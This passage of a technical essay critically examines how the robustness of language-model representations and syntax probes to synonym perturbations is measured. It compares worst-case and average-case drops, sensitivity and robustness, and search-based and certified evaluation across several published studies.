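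The exact size of this improvement is doubtful. For BERT's layer 5, the standard deviation over the six collections is 2.21 tags and the mean is 0.84. The standard deviation of six non-negative numbers can be at most $\sqrt6$ times their mean, which is 2.06 here, and it reaches that limit only when one collection accounts for the entire loss. So either the perturbations improved tagging in at least one collection, which the published algorithm would have recorded as zero, or the figures contain a mistake. The ReLU results for BERT's layer 9 and RoBERTa's layer 5 have the same problem.

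ReLU probes did not remove the damage in the other tasks. BERT's drop in UUAS shrank by about a quarter at layer 5 and two fifths at layer 9, but remained large. Its drop in root accuracy grew from 0.52 to 0.63 at layer 5 and shrank from 0.62 to 0.55 at layer 9. A non-linear probe can therefore find parts of speech in perturbed BERT vectors fairly well, but it still recovers the syntax tree poorly. Either the vectors encode the tree less robustly than parts of speech, or this kind of probe is still a poor way to read it. Testing a structural probe on the same perturbed sentences would help to decide, because a change in one word's vector could not directly affect the distances the probe computes between other words.

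### How far do the vectors move?

La Malfa and colleagues also measured how far each perturbation moved the vectors, using measures that included cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. After one synonym replacement, the cosine similarity was between 0.92 and 0.98. They conclude that even perturbations very close to the original can cause large drops.

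But a high similarity is almost inevitable when most of the words stay the same. Suppose the word vectors of a 14-word sentence, all of equal length, are joined into one long vector. If one word is replaced by another whose vector is at right angles to the original's, the similarity between the two long vectors is 13/14, or about 0.93. GloVe's figure was 0.927. If it was computed this way, the synonyms may have had very different vectors from the words they replaced, and the unchanged words would account for the high figure.

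The distance also doesn't predict which representation will lose the most UUAS. RoBERTa's layer 9 had a similarity of 0.98 and lost 0.42 of UUAS, while Word2Vec had a similarity of 0.92 and lost 0.24. La Malfa and colleagues take such a mismatch as a sign of brittleness. It could also mean that the drop depends more on the probe than on how far the vectors move.

### Attempts to change the representations

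Counter-fitting adjusts word vectors so that synonyms are closer together and antonyms further apart, which should help if synonyms cause trouble because their vectors differ. La Malfa and colleagues applied it to GloVe and found lower scores than ordinary GloVe on unaltered sentences. They describe the counter-fitted vectors as equally brittle.

The reported figures do not show clearly whether counter-fitting helps. Averaged over the six collections, the drop in UUAS is 0.23 with counter-fitting. For ordinary GloVe, it is 0.36 with one synonym replacement in the 2022 version and 0.24 with two in the 2023 version, so counter-fitting seems to help in one comparison and to make no difference in the other. At least two of the three sets of figures for coPOS and coCO replacements also have the wrong label, because drops identical to the last digit in all six collections are reported for one coPOS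 replacement in 2022 and for both two coPOS and two coCO replacements in 2023.

The counter-fitting results are still useful for comparing collections, because La Malfa and colleagues report each one separately. The drop in tree-depth accuracy ranged from 0.07 on TED talks to 0.78 on EWT. Across the eight rows of the table for random words, the average drop in the same task ranged only from 0.28 to 0.39. The choice of text can therefore matter much more than the choice of representation. Small differences between representations could still be consistent, since all were tested on the same six collections, but checking this would require each representation's results on each collection.

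Another experiment used a structural probe to test BERT as it was trained to judge whether film reviews were favourable. The probe recovered less and less of the syntax as training went on, but continuing well past the point where BERT began to overfit the reviews caused no further decline. The scores come from unaltered sentences, so they provide some evidence about how training for one task affects the syntax in the vectors, but little about the effect of perturbations.

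### Two versions with different results

The 2023 version reports much smaller drops than the 2022 version, although it allows more replacements. In 2022, one synonym replacement lowered BERT's UUAS by about 0.45 at both layers. In 2023, two random-word replacements lowered it by between 0.18 and 0.28. Part of the difference comes from adding the last layer, which had the smallest drop. But if the model is the usual 12-layer BERT, the ninth and fifth layers from the end, which were also tested in 2023, are layers 4 and 8, next to layers 5 and 9 from 2022. Their drops of 0.28 and 0.26 are about 60% of the earlier figures.

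The 2023 UUAS figures are close to those of the 2022 ReLU probes, but the tagging losses are not. BERT lost about three tags in 2023, compared with eight for the linear probes and one for the ReLU probes in 2022. A change in the probes, the perturbations or the number of tries could explain the difference. Both versions report severe brittleness.

### The missing average case

The worst-case drop depends on both the budget τ and the number of tries $k$, but the table captions give only τ. La Malfa and colleagues illustrate the method with τ = 1 and $k=1$, where each sentence gets a single perturbation. If they also used $k=1$ in the experiments, their "worst-case" drops are nearly average-case drops, except that improvements count as zero.

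A larger $k$ would change the interpretation considerably. Suppose a probe finds the root of every original sentence, and each replacement has the same independent chance $p$ of making it miss. After $k$ tries, the average worst-case drop in root accuracy is expected to be

$$1-(1-p)^k.$$

Many of the reported drops are close to 0.5. A drop of 0.5 requires $p=0.5$ if $k=1$, but only about 0.07 if $k=10$ and about 0.03 if $k=20$. In this example, $p$ is also the average-case drop. So the same published figure could mean that half of all replacements are harmful, or only about one in 30.

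The procedure for choosing synonyms adds to the uncertainty. As published, coPOS filters candidate replacements, but when only one word changes, the filter cannot improve on the first candidate it accepts. The $k$ tries can then differ only through the choice of word and the order of the candidates. If the code went through both words and candidates in the same order every time, a larger $k$ would add nothing. The code may also depart from the published algorithm, as the negative Spearman drops for tree depth suggest.

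La Malfa and colleagues published only results labelled as worst-case, although their code can also compute the average case. In the code's guide (its README), they describe the code as "very preliminary" and warn that storing the vectors for all the experiments takes about 150 gigabytes. Computing both cases on the same sentences, with the same probes and a stated $k$, would show whether most replacements cause damage or only a few do.

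## Do the two measures capture sensitivity or robustness?

A measure captures sensitivity (how much something changes) if it compares the perturbed output with the model's earlier output, and robustness (whether the model still performs correctly) if it compares the perturbed output with the correct answer. This is true whether one takes the mean or the maximum. There is a good argument that the average-case drop measures sensitivity and only the worst-case drop measures robustness, but it merges the choice of comparison with the choice between mean and maximum.

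### What robustness adds to sensitivity

Giordano, Broderick and Jordan (2018), in *Covariances, Robustness, and Variational Bayes*, distinguish the two terms for Bayesian statistics. A Bayesian statistician chooses a prior (a probability distribution that expresses beliefs held before seeing the data), updates it with the data, and reports some average under the updated distribution. Other people might reasonably have chosen another prior, so it matters how much the result depends on that choice. Let $\alpha$ be a number that sets the prior, $\alpha_0$ its chosen value, and $\mathbb{E}_\alpha[g]$ the reported result. The local sensitivity is the derivative

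$$S=\frac{d\,\mathbb{E}_\alpha[g]}{d\alpha}\bigg|_{\alpha=\alpha_0}.$$

If $S=2$, raising $\alpha$ by 0.1 raises the result by about 0.2. Anyone who does the calculation correctly gets the same number. Judging whether the result is robust is more subjective, because the statistician must decide how far $\alpha$ could reasonably vary and how much change in the result would be too much.

Giordano and colleagues would ideally find the lowest and highest results over all reasonable values of $\alpha$, which they call a measure of global robustness. These are usually too hard to calculate, so they use the derivative instead. Even the exact lowest and highest results depend on someone's judgment about which values are reasonable.

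The same two decisions arise for syntax. One is which replacements to allow. In an example from La Malfa and colleagues, the synonym method turned a sentence about a windpipe cell into "A trachea cubicle already knows it's a windpipe cubicle". The parser Stanza produced the same syntax tree for both sentences. The altered sentence is a reasonable test of whether the vectors encode syntax independently of meaning, but a poor test of how a model performs on text that people write.

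The other decision is which losses matter. Suppose someone wants to extract who did what to whom from "The dog chased a cat". UUAS counts losing the link between "a" and "cat" the same as losing the link between "dog" and "chased", but only the second loss would matter much to them.

Syntax also differs from the Bayesian case because a probe's output has a known correct answer. We can therefore check whether the output stays correct, as well as whether it stays the same. The statistician has no known correct answer to compare with, so a robust result can only be one that changes little.

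### Can an average measure robustness?

The argument for reserving the word "robustness" for worst cases is that robustness to a set of changes is a claim about all of them. The maximum fits this claim because a sentence's largest drop is at most 0.1 if and only if every drop is at most 0.1.

The mean does not fit it because a small mean drop can hide a large individual one. Representation B, discussed earlier, had a mean drop of only 0.1, but one replacement caused a drop of 0.4. If no drop is negative and the mean is $m$, the share of perturbations with a drop of at least $t$ can be as high as $m/t$. If some drops are negative, the share can be higher still, because gains offset losses in the mean.

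Those failures may also matter more than their frequency suggests. An attacker would choose the replacements that cause them. Even without an attacker, the failures might all involve one verb that is rare in general but common in a particular user's texts.

This shows that a mean cannot support a claim about every perturbation, but some claims about robustness are not about every perturbation. "This system recognises 95% of words correctly in street noise" is also a claim about whether correct performance survives, and an average is the right way to test it. Hendrycks and Dietterich point out that speech researchers pay more attention to common noise than to adversarial sounds, because common noise is everywhere and the problems it causes are unsolved. Hendrycks and Dietterich also use an average as their measure for corrupted images. They add that adversarial examples became so popular that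 many papers use "robustness" and "adversarial robustness" interchangeably, so the restriction to worst cases is partly a habit of that literature.

An average-case measure needs a justified distribution of perturbations because its value depends on how often each perturbation occurs in the sample. There is no particular reason to think random WordNet synonyms reflect how people vary their sentences, so an average over them measures little beyond robustness to random synonyms.

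With the worst-case measure, the researcher has to judge which perturbations to allow, rather than how common each one is. The result depends heavily on that judgement, because a single perturbation can determine the maximum.

### Two separate choices

The table sorts several measures by the two choices, with measures of sensitivity in the left column and measures of robustness in the right.

| | Compared with the model's own earlier output or vectors | Compared with the correct answer |
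|---|---|---|
| **Mean over perturbations** | Prediction stability (Hendrycks and Dietterich) | Average-case drop; accuracy on corrupted images |
| **Worst perturbation for each input** | ε-robustness (La Malfa and colleagues); the stability score $R_{stab}$ (described below) | Average worst-case drop; accuracy under adversarial attack |

Prediction stability is the probability that an image classifier $f$ gives the same label before and after a slight change $e$, such as a small tilt:

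$$\mathbb{E}_{e\sim\mathcal{E}}\Big[\mathbb{P}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big(f(e(x))=f(x)\big)\Big].$$

The comparison does not use the correct label $y$. Hendrycks and Dietterich estimated this probability by counting how often the predicted label changed from one frame to the next. Their sequences had more than 30 frames in which, for example, an object slowly grows or the picture slides sideways. For ResNet-18, a standard network, the label changed 15.6% of the time when the scale varied. They call this measure "perturbation robustness", but a network that gave every frame the same wrong label would get a perfect score.

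Their results also show that a network with fewer errors on corrupted images can have less stable labels. VGG networks made more errors on these images than ResNets, but their labels were as stable or more so. Adding batch normalisation, a step that rescales the numbers inside a network, to VGG-19 cut its error score on corrupted images from 88.9 to 81.6 (on a scale where the older AlexNet scores 100) but made its labels less stable.

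The two properties can also improve together. ResNeXt-101, a larger network than ResNet-50, had a lower error score (62.2 compared with 76.7) and a lower score for label changes, measured on a similar scale (43.2 compared with 58.0).

The stability score in the bottom left cell comes from a doctoral thesis. Maloyan (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models*, defines it for models that write text:

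$$R_{stab}=\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[1-\max_{x'}D_T(x,x')\Big].$$

Here $x$ is a prompt, $x'$ is a slightly changed version, and $D_T$ ranges from 0 to 1. The model first writes a reply to $x$. At each position in that reply, it then assigns probabilities to every possible next token (a word or part of a word) twice, once given $x$ and the reply so far, and once given $x'$ and the same reply so far. $D_T$ is the difference between the two sets of probabilities, averaged over all positions.

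A score of 1 means that no permitted change to the prompt affects these probabilities. $R_{stab}$ measures worst-case sensitivity, although Maloyan presents it as a measure of robustness. A model that gave the same false answer to every wording would score 1. The thesis partly reflects this distinction, since it calls $D_T$ a "directed sensitivity measure" and defines resistance to attacks separately.

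The worst-case drop of La Malfa and colleagues belongs in the right column according to their description of the experiments. But their published algorithm compares the probe's two outputs with each other, which puts the drop in the left column.

Suppose the probe first predicts the chain The–dog–chased–a–cat, which has three of the four correct links, and then predicts the correct tree after a replacement. One link in four has changed, so the sensitivity is 0.25. The drop in UUAS is −0.25 because the score rises from 0.75 to 1. If we compare the two outputs, this sentence counts as a failure even though its score improved.

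### When gains and losses cancel

An average drop can even be a poor measure of sensitivity. Suppose four perturbations of a sentence change the UUAS by the same amount, but two raise it and two lower it. The first row below shows this case, and the other two rows show what happens if all four lower the score or all four raise it.

| Drops | Mean drop | Mean absolute change | Largest drop |
|---|---|---|---|
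| −0.2, −0.2, 0.2, 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| −0.2, −0.2, −0.2, −0.2 | −0.2 | 0.2 | −0.2 |

The mean absolute change ignores the direction of each change. It is 0.2 in all three rows because the score is equally sensitive in each case. The mean drop is 0 in the first row, even though every perturbation changed the score, because the probe recovers as many links on average as before. The mean drop therefore reflects robustness rather than how much the score moved.

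The largest drop is the same in the first two rows, so it cannot distinguish a sentence that loses links half the time from one that always loses them. Telling all three rows apart with a single figure requires the mean drop, but the mean drop alone would not show that the first row contains any losses.

Even the mean absolute change can understate sensitivity, because it is based on scores. If a replacement makes the probe lose one correct link and gain another, the UUAS stays the same but the tree changes. The most direct measure of the predicted tree's sensitivity is the number of links that differ between the two predictions, which can be counted without the correct tree.

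### Defining robustness by distance

A representation is ε-robust if every permitted perturbation moves the model's vectors by less than ε. This definition does not involve a probe or a correct answer, so a model that gave every sentence the same vectors would be ε-robust for any positive ε, even though no probe could recover any syntax from them.

With ordinary Euclidean distance, the definition also depends on the units. Dividing all of a model's vectors by 100 makes every distance 100 times smaller. A probe can undo this by making its weights 100 times larger, so the available information is the same, but the representation now looks 100 times more robust. (Cosine similarity does not have this problem, because it ignores the length of vectors.)

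La Malfa and colleagues suggest using the definition to develop models by "maximizing ε while maintaining good performance". This seems to be a slip, since a larger ε makes the condition easier to satisfy. The aim should be the smallest ε for which the condition holds.

They consider a definition based on probing tasks more informative, and they call a representation that meets it syntactically robust. It requires that, for each task,

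$$\text{dist}\big(\psi(s),\psi(s')\big)<\varepsilon\;\Longrightarrow\;c\big(f(\psi(s)),f(\psi(s'))\big)<\delta.$$

As before, $\psi$ is the language model and $f$ the probe. The function $c$ measures the difference between two outputs of the probe, and $\delta$ is the largest difference allowed. La Malfa and colleagues write a performance score in place of $c$, but the condition makes sense only if a high value means that the outputs differ. The condition requires the probe's output to stay close if the vectors stay close.

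An "if–then" condition is true whenever its "if" part is false. Here, that means a representation passes automatically if its vectors move by at least ε under every perturbation. Take ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.1, and suppose that two representations, C and D, behave as follows under every synonym replacement:

| | Distance moved by the vectors | Share of predicted links that change | Syntactically robust? |
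|---|---|---|---|
| **C** | 5 | 0.9 | Yes |
| **D** | 0.05 | 0.2 | No |

C passes because its vectors always move too far for the condition to apply, even though the probe's tree changes almost completely. D fails because its vectors stay close and the tree changes somewhat. Multiplying D's vectors by 100 and dividing the probe's weights accordingly would make D pass. The predicted trees would be the same, but the vectors would now move by 5. Larger vectors thus make this definition easier to satisfy and ε-robustness harder to satisfy.

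The condition also compares the probe's output only with its own earlier output. A probe that always predicted the same wrong tree would meet it. Yet the informal description by La Malfa and colleagues asks for more: a robust representation should let probes solve the tasks accurately and should behave consistently under slight changes that preserve syntax. A definition closer to that description would limit the change to the sentence instead of the distance between vectors:

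$$\mathcal{L}\big(f(\psi(s)),t\big)\ge p\quad\text{and}\quad\Delta(s,s')\le\delta\quad\text{for every permitted } s'.$$

In the first part, $t$ is the correct tree, and the probe's score on the original sentence must be at least $p$. The second part limits the drop in score for every permitted perturbation, however far the vectors move. Giordano and colleagues say that a sensitivity figure cannot supply the judgements needed to set $p$, δ and the permitted perturbations.

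The flaw in the published definition does not affect the experiments of La Malfa and colleagues, because their algorithm tests every perturbation it generates without checking whether the vectors stay within ε.

### When low sensitivity guarantees robustness

A correct answer that does not change is still correct. After a perturbation that preserves the correct answer, a model's answer can therefore be wrong only if it was already wrong or if the perturbation changed it. Maloyan proves a theorem based on this reasoning. Let $R_{class}$ be the share of inputs for which no permitted change alters the model's decision, β the share of original inputs with a bad output, and $V$ the probability of a bad output under attack. If the attack makes only permitted changes, then

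$$V\le\beta+(1-R_{class}).$$

The same argument works for a probe and the worst replacement in each sentence. Suppose a probe finds the root in 80 of 100 sentences, and some permitted replacement changes its answer in 15 of the 100. At most 20 + 15 = 35 sentences can have a wrong answer under their worst replacement, so at least 65 keep the right one. The number could be as high as 80 if the probe had already got all 15 of the changed sentences wrong.

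Maloyan also gives the simpler bound $V\le 1-R_{class}$, but only for models that never produce bad outputs on unperturbed inputs. Syntax probes are far from meeting this condition.

A similar bound holds for UUAS. Each correct link that the probe loses was in its first tree and is missing from its second, so the drop in UUAS cannot exceed the share of predicted links that changed. Low sensitivity of the output therefore limits the drop. If only 5% of links change, UUAS can fall by at most 0.05. If 50% change, it could fall by as much as 0.5, stay the same or rise, so high sensitivity does not prove that UUAS has dropped.

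The distance between vectors does not by itself limit how much a probe's output can change, because a small movement can cause a large change when the probe has large weights. To set a limit, one would also need to know the largest change in output that the probe can produce for a movement of a given size.

For a model that gives probabilities instead of a single answer, one can use the total variation distance $D_{TV}$, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event. The probability of the correct answer cannot fall by more than this distance, so

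$$\mathbb{P}(\text{wrong after the change})\le\mathbb{P}(\text{wrong before})+D_{TV}.$$

A low average sensitivity limits the average loss, as averaging over perturbations shows, but it does not limit the worst-case loss. Taking the maximum over perturbations shows that a low worst-case sensitivity limits the worst-case loss.

Hiremath and Hiremath (2026), in *Sensitivity-Uncertainty Alignment in Large Language Models*, take this last step. They define sensitivity as the mean difference between a model's output probabilities before and after a perturbation, because the mean can be estimated by sampling and reflects typical behaviour. They correctly note that the maximum difference is never smaller than the mean. They also bound the risk under the worst perturbation by the original risk plus a constant times the maximum difference. They then replace the maximum with the mean, subtract a term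 for the model's uncertainty, and claim that the bound still holds.

A simple case refutes the claim. Suppose a model gives the correct answer to a question a probability of 100%. Its probabilities stay the same in 99 of 100 rewordings, but in the remaining one it gives the correct answer and a wrong answer 50% each. The total variation distance for that rewording is 0.5, so the mean over all 100 is 0.005. The original risk and the original uncertainty are both zero, so by the new bound the risk is at most 0.005 under any rewording. However, the risk is 0.5 under the rewording that changes the probabilities.

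Hiremath and Hiremath calculate the "risk" in this result from the model's own probabilities, not from its actual errors. It is the chance that the model's answer is wrong if those probabilities are right. A model that switched from complete certainty in the right answer to complete certainty in a wrong one would have zero risk both times. So even the valid bound, which uses the maximum, limits how much the model's confidence can fall but doesn't limit how many mistakes it will make.

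Two results in Maloyan's thesis have a similar limitation. They are called a necessary and a sufficient condition for robustness, but both concern $R_{stab}$:

- If $R_{stab}$ is 0.99, the largest difference $D_T$ for each prompt averages 0.01. It follows that at most 10% of prompts can have a permitted change that causes a difference above 0.1.
- If changing a prompt by $n$ words never causes a difference of more than $Ln$, for some constant $L$, and the budget is τ words, then $R_{stab}$ is at least $1-L\tau$. With $L=0.02$ and τ = 5, it is at least 0.9.

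Both results are correct and follow almost directly from the definition of $R_{stab}$. They relate the sensitivity of individual prompts to an overall sensitivity score, so neither shows that a model's answers stay correct. According to Maloyan, using $R_{stab}$ to bound bad outputs is an open problem.

Random testing can also disprove a claim of worst-case stability, since the worst perturbation changes a model's decision at least as often as a random one. Maloyan states this as an upper limit on $R_{class}$, based on how often two randomly drawn inputs are close together and lead to different decisions. That limit is of little use for text, because two randomly drawn sentences almost never differ by only a word or two. Deliberately generated perturbations give a much more useful limit.

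### More robust and more sensitive at once

Sensitivity and robustness can rise together in models that write computer code. In *ReCode*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2022) changed programming tasks in more than 30 ways that should not alter their meaning, such as adding typos or renaming variables. They then ran the models' programs on tests to check objectively whether each program worked.

One of their scores, Robust Pass, is the share of problems that a model solves in every changed version. Another, Robust Relative, is the share of problems for which the result changes in either direction. It counts a problem if the model solved the original but failed at least one changed version, or failed the original but solved at least one changed version. Robust Pass measures worst-case robustness. Robust Relative measures the sensitivity of success, since it treats gains and losses alike. (It ignores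 a switch from one wrong program to another.)

In CodeGen models, going from 2 billion to 16 billion parameters raised the average Robust Pass from 0.174 to 0.217 and the average Robust Relative from 27.9% to 35.9%. The larger model solved more problems whatever the wording, but its results also changed on more problems.

The table helps to explain this by converting the published percentages into numbers of problems. It covers changes to the written task description in HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. The conversion assumes that if a model solved every changed version of a problem, it also solved the original.

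| Model | Solved originally | Solved in every version | Lost in some version | Gained in some version | Changed in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, 6 billion | 20 | 6 | 14 | 4 | 18 |
| CodeGen, 2 billion | 38 | 20 | 18 | 16 | 34 |
| CodeGen, 16 billion | 50 | 21 | 29 | 29 | 58 |

GPT-J's results changed least, but it also solved the fewest problems in every version. A model that solved no problems would do even better on Robust Relative, with a score of zero.

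Wang and colleagues suggest that larger models may be overfitting, meaning that they rely on accidental patterns in their training data that a rewording can break. Another possible reason, based on the table, is that the larger CodeGen model solved 12 more of the original problems, so it had more correct answers that a rewording could turn wrong. It also solved 29 problems in at least one rewording after failing the original, compared with 16 for the smaller model.

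Each problem had up to 50 reworded descriptions (ten types of change, with five random versions of each). If a model can solve a problem only some of the time, its result will almost certainly differ on at least one of them. Many of the extra changes may therefore come from problems that the larger model can solve only some of the time.

For these descriptions, the gain in robustness is negligible, at 21 problems compared with 20. The gain is clearer when only the function's name changes. The number of problems solved in every version then rose from 23 to 35, while the number of changed results also rose, from 23 to 32.

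Some of the losses may also be unfair because the changes altered the task's meaning. Five annotators compared a sample of changed tasks with the originals, and a majority judged the meaning exactly preserved in 90% of cases. With dozens of versions per problem, even a small share of faulty ones could make many problems look unsolved under Robust Pass.

A third score, Robust Drop, is the share of originally solved problems that a model fails in at least one altered version. It is higher for the larger CodeGen model than for the smaller one when the description changes (58% against 47%), but lower when the function's name changes (30% against 39%). Robust Pass suits someone who needs a working program whatever the wording, and Robust Drop suits someone who wants to know how far to trust an existing success. Robust Relative suits neither purpose, because it rises as much when a model newly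 solves a problem as when it newly fails one.

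## What does a search for the worst perturbation find?

A large worst-case drop may come from a real weakness in the representation, a long search, or a faulty perturbation that changed the correct tree. Longer searches turn up rarer failures and larger chance fluctuations. In attacks on text classifiers, faulty perturbations seem to explain much of the damage. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, tightened the rules for acceptable synonyms until human judges generally agreed that the meaning survived. One attack's success rate then fell from 85–95% to 5–15%.

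### How much a search can miss

The formula $1-(1-p)^k$, used earlier for root accuracy, gives the chance that $k$ random tries include at least one harmful perturbation when a share $p$ are harmful:

| Share of perturbations that cause failure | 10 tries | 100 tries | 1,000 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63.2% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 63.4% | over 99.9% |
| 5% | 40.1% | 99.4% | over 99.9% |

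If one replacement in 100 is harmful, a search that tries 10 replacements per sentence finds a failure in about a tenth of the sentences, and a search that tries 100 finds a failure in almost two thirds.

Real classifiers seem to have rare failures of this kind. *Quantifying Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (2022) reports that almost every input has word substitutions close to it that fool a well-trained model, but that these are a very small share of the possible substitutions. In 90.66% of the regions tested, each consisting of the permitted substitutions around one input, the model withstood a random substitution with a probability above 0.9. A model that withstands 95% of random substitutions would still fail on 99% of texts if someone tried 100 random substitutions on each.

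Most attacks on classifiers use a guided search. TextFooler, the attack that Morris and colleagues modified, ranks the words of a text by their influence on the prediction and replaces the most influential first. Another attack uses a genetic algorithm, which keeps a population of altered texts and repeatedly combines the most promising ones. Morris and colleagues ran both searches under the same rules for acceptable synonyms. With lenient rules, the genetic search succeeded on 95.0% of texts and TextFooler's on 91.1%. With strict rules, the figures were 12.0% and 10.6%. The genetic search's success rate was thus one to four percentage points higher, but it needed between 40 and 160 times as many queries to the model. Switching from lenient to strict rules lowered both success rates by about 80 points.

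La Malfa and colleagues choose synonym replacements at random, so extra tries would probably matter more in their test than in these guided searches.

### Checking every perturbation

For short sentences and small budgets, testing every allowed perturbation avoids the question of $k$. The earlier example of a 20-word sentence with five synonyms per word has 4,850 perturbations with one or two changes. Allowing a third change adds $\binom{20}{3}\times 5^3$, or 142,500. If every word can change, there are $6^{20}$ versions including the original, or about 3.7 quadrillion.

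With a budget of two replacements per sentence, 1,000 sentences would need 4.85 million runs of the model, which would take hours for a model of BERT's size on a modern graphics processor. The real number would be lower because words like "the" and "of" have no synonyms. Full enumeration gives the exact worst drop and the exact average for the chosen list of synonyms, and shows how many replacements cause the damage.

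For long texts, enumeration is hopeless. Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, allowed every word of a film review to change and counted a median of $10^{31}$ versions per review. They used interval bound propagation, which covers all the versions in one calculation:

1. For each position in the text, collect the vectors of all the permitted words.
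2. Record the lowest and highest value of each coordinate.
3. Work out the lowest and highest value that each unit in the next layer could take. A unit that computes $2a-b$, with $a$ between 0 and 1 and $b$ between 0.2 and 0.5, must lie between −0.5 and 1.8.
4. Continue to the output. If the least favourable output still gives the right label, no combination of permitted words can cause an error.

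The ranges also include vectors that belong to no permitted word, so a model can fail this test and still be robust. The share of texts that pass is therefore a lower bound on worst-case accuracy. Accuracy under a search attack is an upper bound, because the search may have missed something. For a convolutional network that classified film reviews, Jia and colleagues obtained these bounds:

| Training | Lower bound (certified) | Upper bound (genetic search) |
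|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.1% | 7.9% |
| With randomly perturbed reviews added | 0.3% | 35.2% |
| To make the certified bound as good as possible | 74.2% | 75.0% |

In the second row, the true worst-case accuracy could be almost anything up to 35%. The bounds are close only for the network that Jia and colleagues trained for the purpose, and this training cut its accuracy on unaltered reviews from 89% to 81%. Certifying 1,000 reviews for that network took five seconds, while the genetic search took more than three hours.

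This limits the use of certification for syntax, where the aim is to test an existing representation. With GloVe vectors, interval bounds would apply directly to the ReLU probes of La Malfa and colleagues, because the method handles the kinds of layer in those probes. But the bounds would probably be too loose to be useful unless someone trained new probes to tighten them. With BERT, the ranges could widen over many more layers.

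*SAFER* (Ye, Gong and Liu, 2020) certifies classifiers as large as BERT with a different method. It makes many copies of a text with random synonym replacements, combines the model's answers to them, and uses the statistics of those answers to prove that no permitted substitution can change the combined result. The method needs only the model's outputs, so it works with any architecture, but the guarantee covers the combined system and not the original model on its own.

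Levy, Ashrov and Katz (2025), in *Towards Robust LLMs*, consider exact verification impractical for today's large models and estimate the probability of failure instead. They make up to 1,000 versions of a sentence by replacing words with near neighbours in Word2Vec, and record the model's confidence in its second choice of answer for each version. They then fit a normal distribution to these values, transforming them first if necessary, to estimate how often the second choice would become the model's answer. On networks small enough for an exact count, the estimate was within 1% of the true figure. This is an average-case measure, and its estimates of rare failures depend on the fitted distribution being accurate in its tail.

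### Chance and the maximum

Suppose that a representation's drops are normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The largest drop in $k$ independent tries then averages 1.16σ for 5 tries, 1.54σ for 10 and 2.51σ for 100. If σ is 0.1, a search with 100 tries finds an average worst-case drop of 0.25, even though the representation's average-case drop is zero. The published algorithm of La Malfa and colleagues counts negative drops as zero, so even a single try averages 0.40σ.

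If the drops have a mean μ other than zero, one adds μ to these figures. The number of tries can then decide which of two representations looks more brittle:

| Tries per sentence | E (mean 0.10, σ = 0.02) | F (mean 0.05, σ = 0.10) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| 5 | 0.12 | 0.17 |
| 10 | 0.13 | 0.20 |
| 100 | 0.15 | 0.30 |

E looks twice as brittle as F with one try, but half as brittle with 100 tries. The table leaves out how the algorithm treats negative drops. These figures are only a rough guide to real data, because UUAS changes in steps of one link and cannot fall below zero.

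The noise here comes from training the probe, since a frozen model and a trained probe give the same output every time. A second probe, trained from a different random start, would make slightly different mistakes, so a different replacement might look worst. Choosing the worst replacement for each sentence with one probe and measuring the drop with another would test for this. The second probe should show little more than the average-case drop if the damage was specific to the first, but a larger drop if the replacement really makes the syntax harder to read from the vectors.

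Averages are easier to interpret because they have a standard margin of error. For $n$ sentences whose mean drops have standard deviation $s$, the 95% confidence interval is roughly the average plus or minus $1.96\,s/\sqrt n$. With 1,000 sentences and $s=0.3$, the margin is about ±0.02. Here $n$ must count sentences, not perturbations, because 50 perturbations of the same sentence tend to give similar drops. One can compute the same interval for the average worst-case drop, but it accounts only for the choice of sentences and does not correct for perturbations that the search never tried.

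Harmful perturbations may also exist even when random sampling finds none. If a share $p$ of perturbations are harmful, $N$ random draws all miss them with probability $(1-p)^N$. This probability is 0.05 when $p\approx 3/N$, so 100 draws without a failure give 95% confidence that at most about 3% of perturbations are harmful. For a sentence with 4,850 possible perturbations, that could still be as many as about 145.

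### Faulty perturbations

A search for the largest drop tends to pick replacements that change the true tree, because a probe then loses points even if it reads the new sentence correctly. If 2% of replacements are faulty in this way, they affect 2% of sentences with one try per sentence, 18% with 10 tries, and 87% with 100. A longer search finds more real failures but also more false ones.

*Double Perturbation* (2021) provides direct evidence of this selection. It searches for sentences, close to those in a test set, in which replacing one word with a synonym changes a classifier's prediction. Human annotators then judged the sentiment before and after each swap. Swaps were faulty, meaning that they changed the sentiment, in 15% of the original sentences and 29% of the sentences the search found, although the comparison rests on only 100 successful attacks.

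La Malfa and colleagues list some of the most disruptive synonym replacements they found in a test that allowed up to three changes. One turned "Drs. Ali work wonders" into "Drs. Ali oeuvre wonders". "Oeuvre" is a synonym of the noun "work", but in this sentence "work" is the verb and the root of the tree. The new version has no clear verb, so it makes little sense to penalise a probe for missing the old root.

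Another replacement turned "Environment Canada spokeswoman" into "surround Canada spokeswoman". WordNet lists "surround" as a noun meaning surroundings, but most readers would read it as a verb. In a third sentence, "close to the Hudson River" became "finis to the Hudson River", because "close" can also mean an ending.

WordNet lists "work" in both noun sets and verb sets, so a replacement keeps the part of speech only if the program chooses the right kind of set. The coPOS filter should catch the remaining errors by using Stanza to measure how much each candidate changes the tree. But the published algorithm accepts the first candidate that changes any word, however much it disrupts the tree. A later candidate replaces it only if it changes more words and disrupts the tree less, so if "oeuvre" comes first, a better synonym for the same word cannot replace it.

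Relying on a parser has its own risk, because Stanza could miss a real change in the tree. Morris (2020), in *Second-Order NLP Adversarial Examples*, points out that when one model is used to check whether a test of another model is fair, an apparent failure may be the checking model's error. In one example, "Two men are sitting down" became "Two women are standing down". An automatic similarity measure rated the two versions 0.93 out of 1, so a standard attack would have accepted the change and counted the tested model's correct new answer as a failure.

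Morris also found that attacks on classifiers succeeded more than twice as often as attacks designed to fool the judge, and concluded that most reported failures were probably genuine. That comparison does not show how often the judge errs in an ordinary attack, because the attack on the judge deliberately replaced words with their opposites.

### What human judges found

Morris and colleagues tested the rules themselves. TextFooler requires a replacement to have a similar vector to the original word, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.5. They raised this to 0.9, required a similarity of 0.98 between the sentences, and added a grammar checker. The target was BERT, trained for each task:

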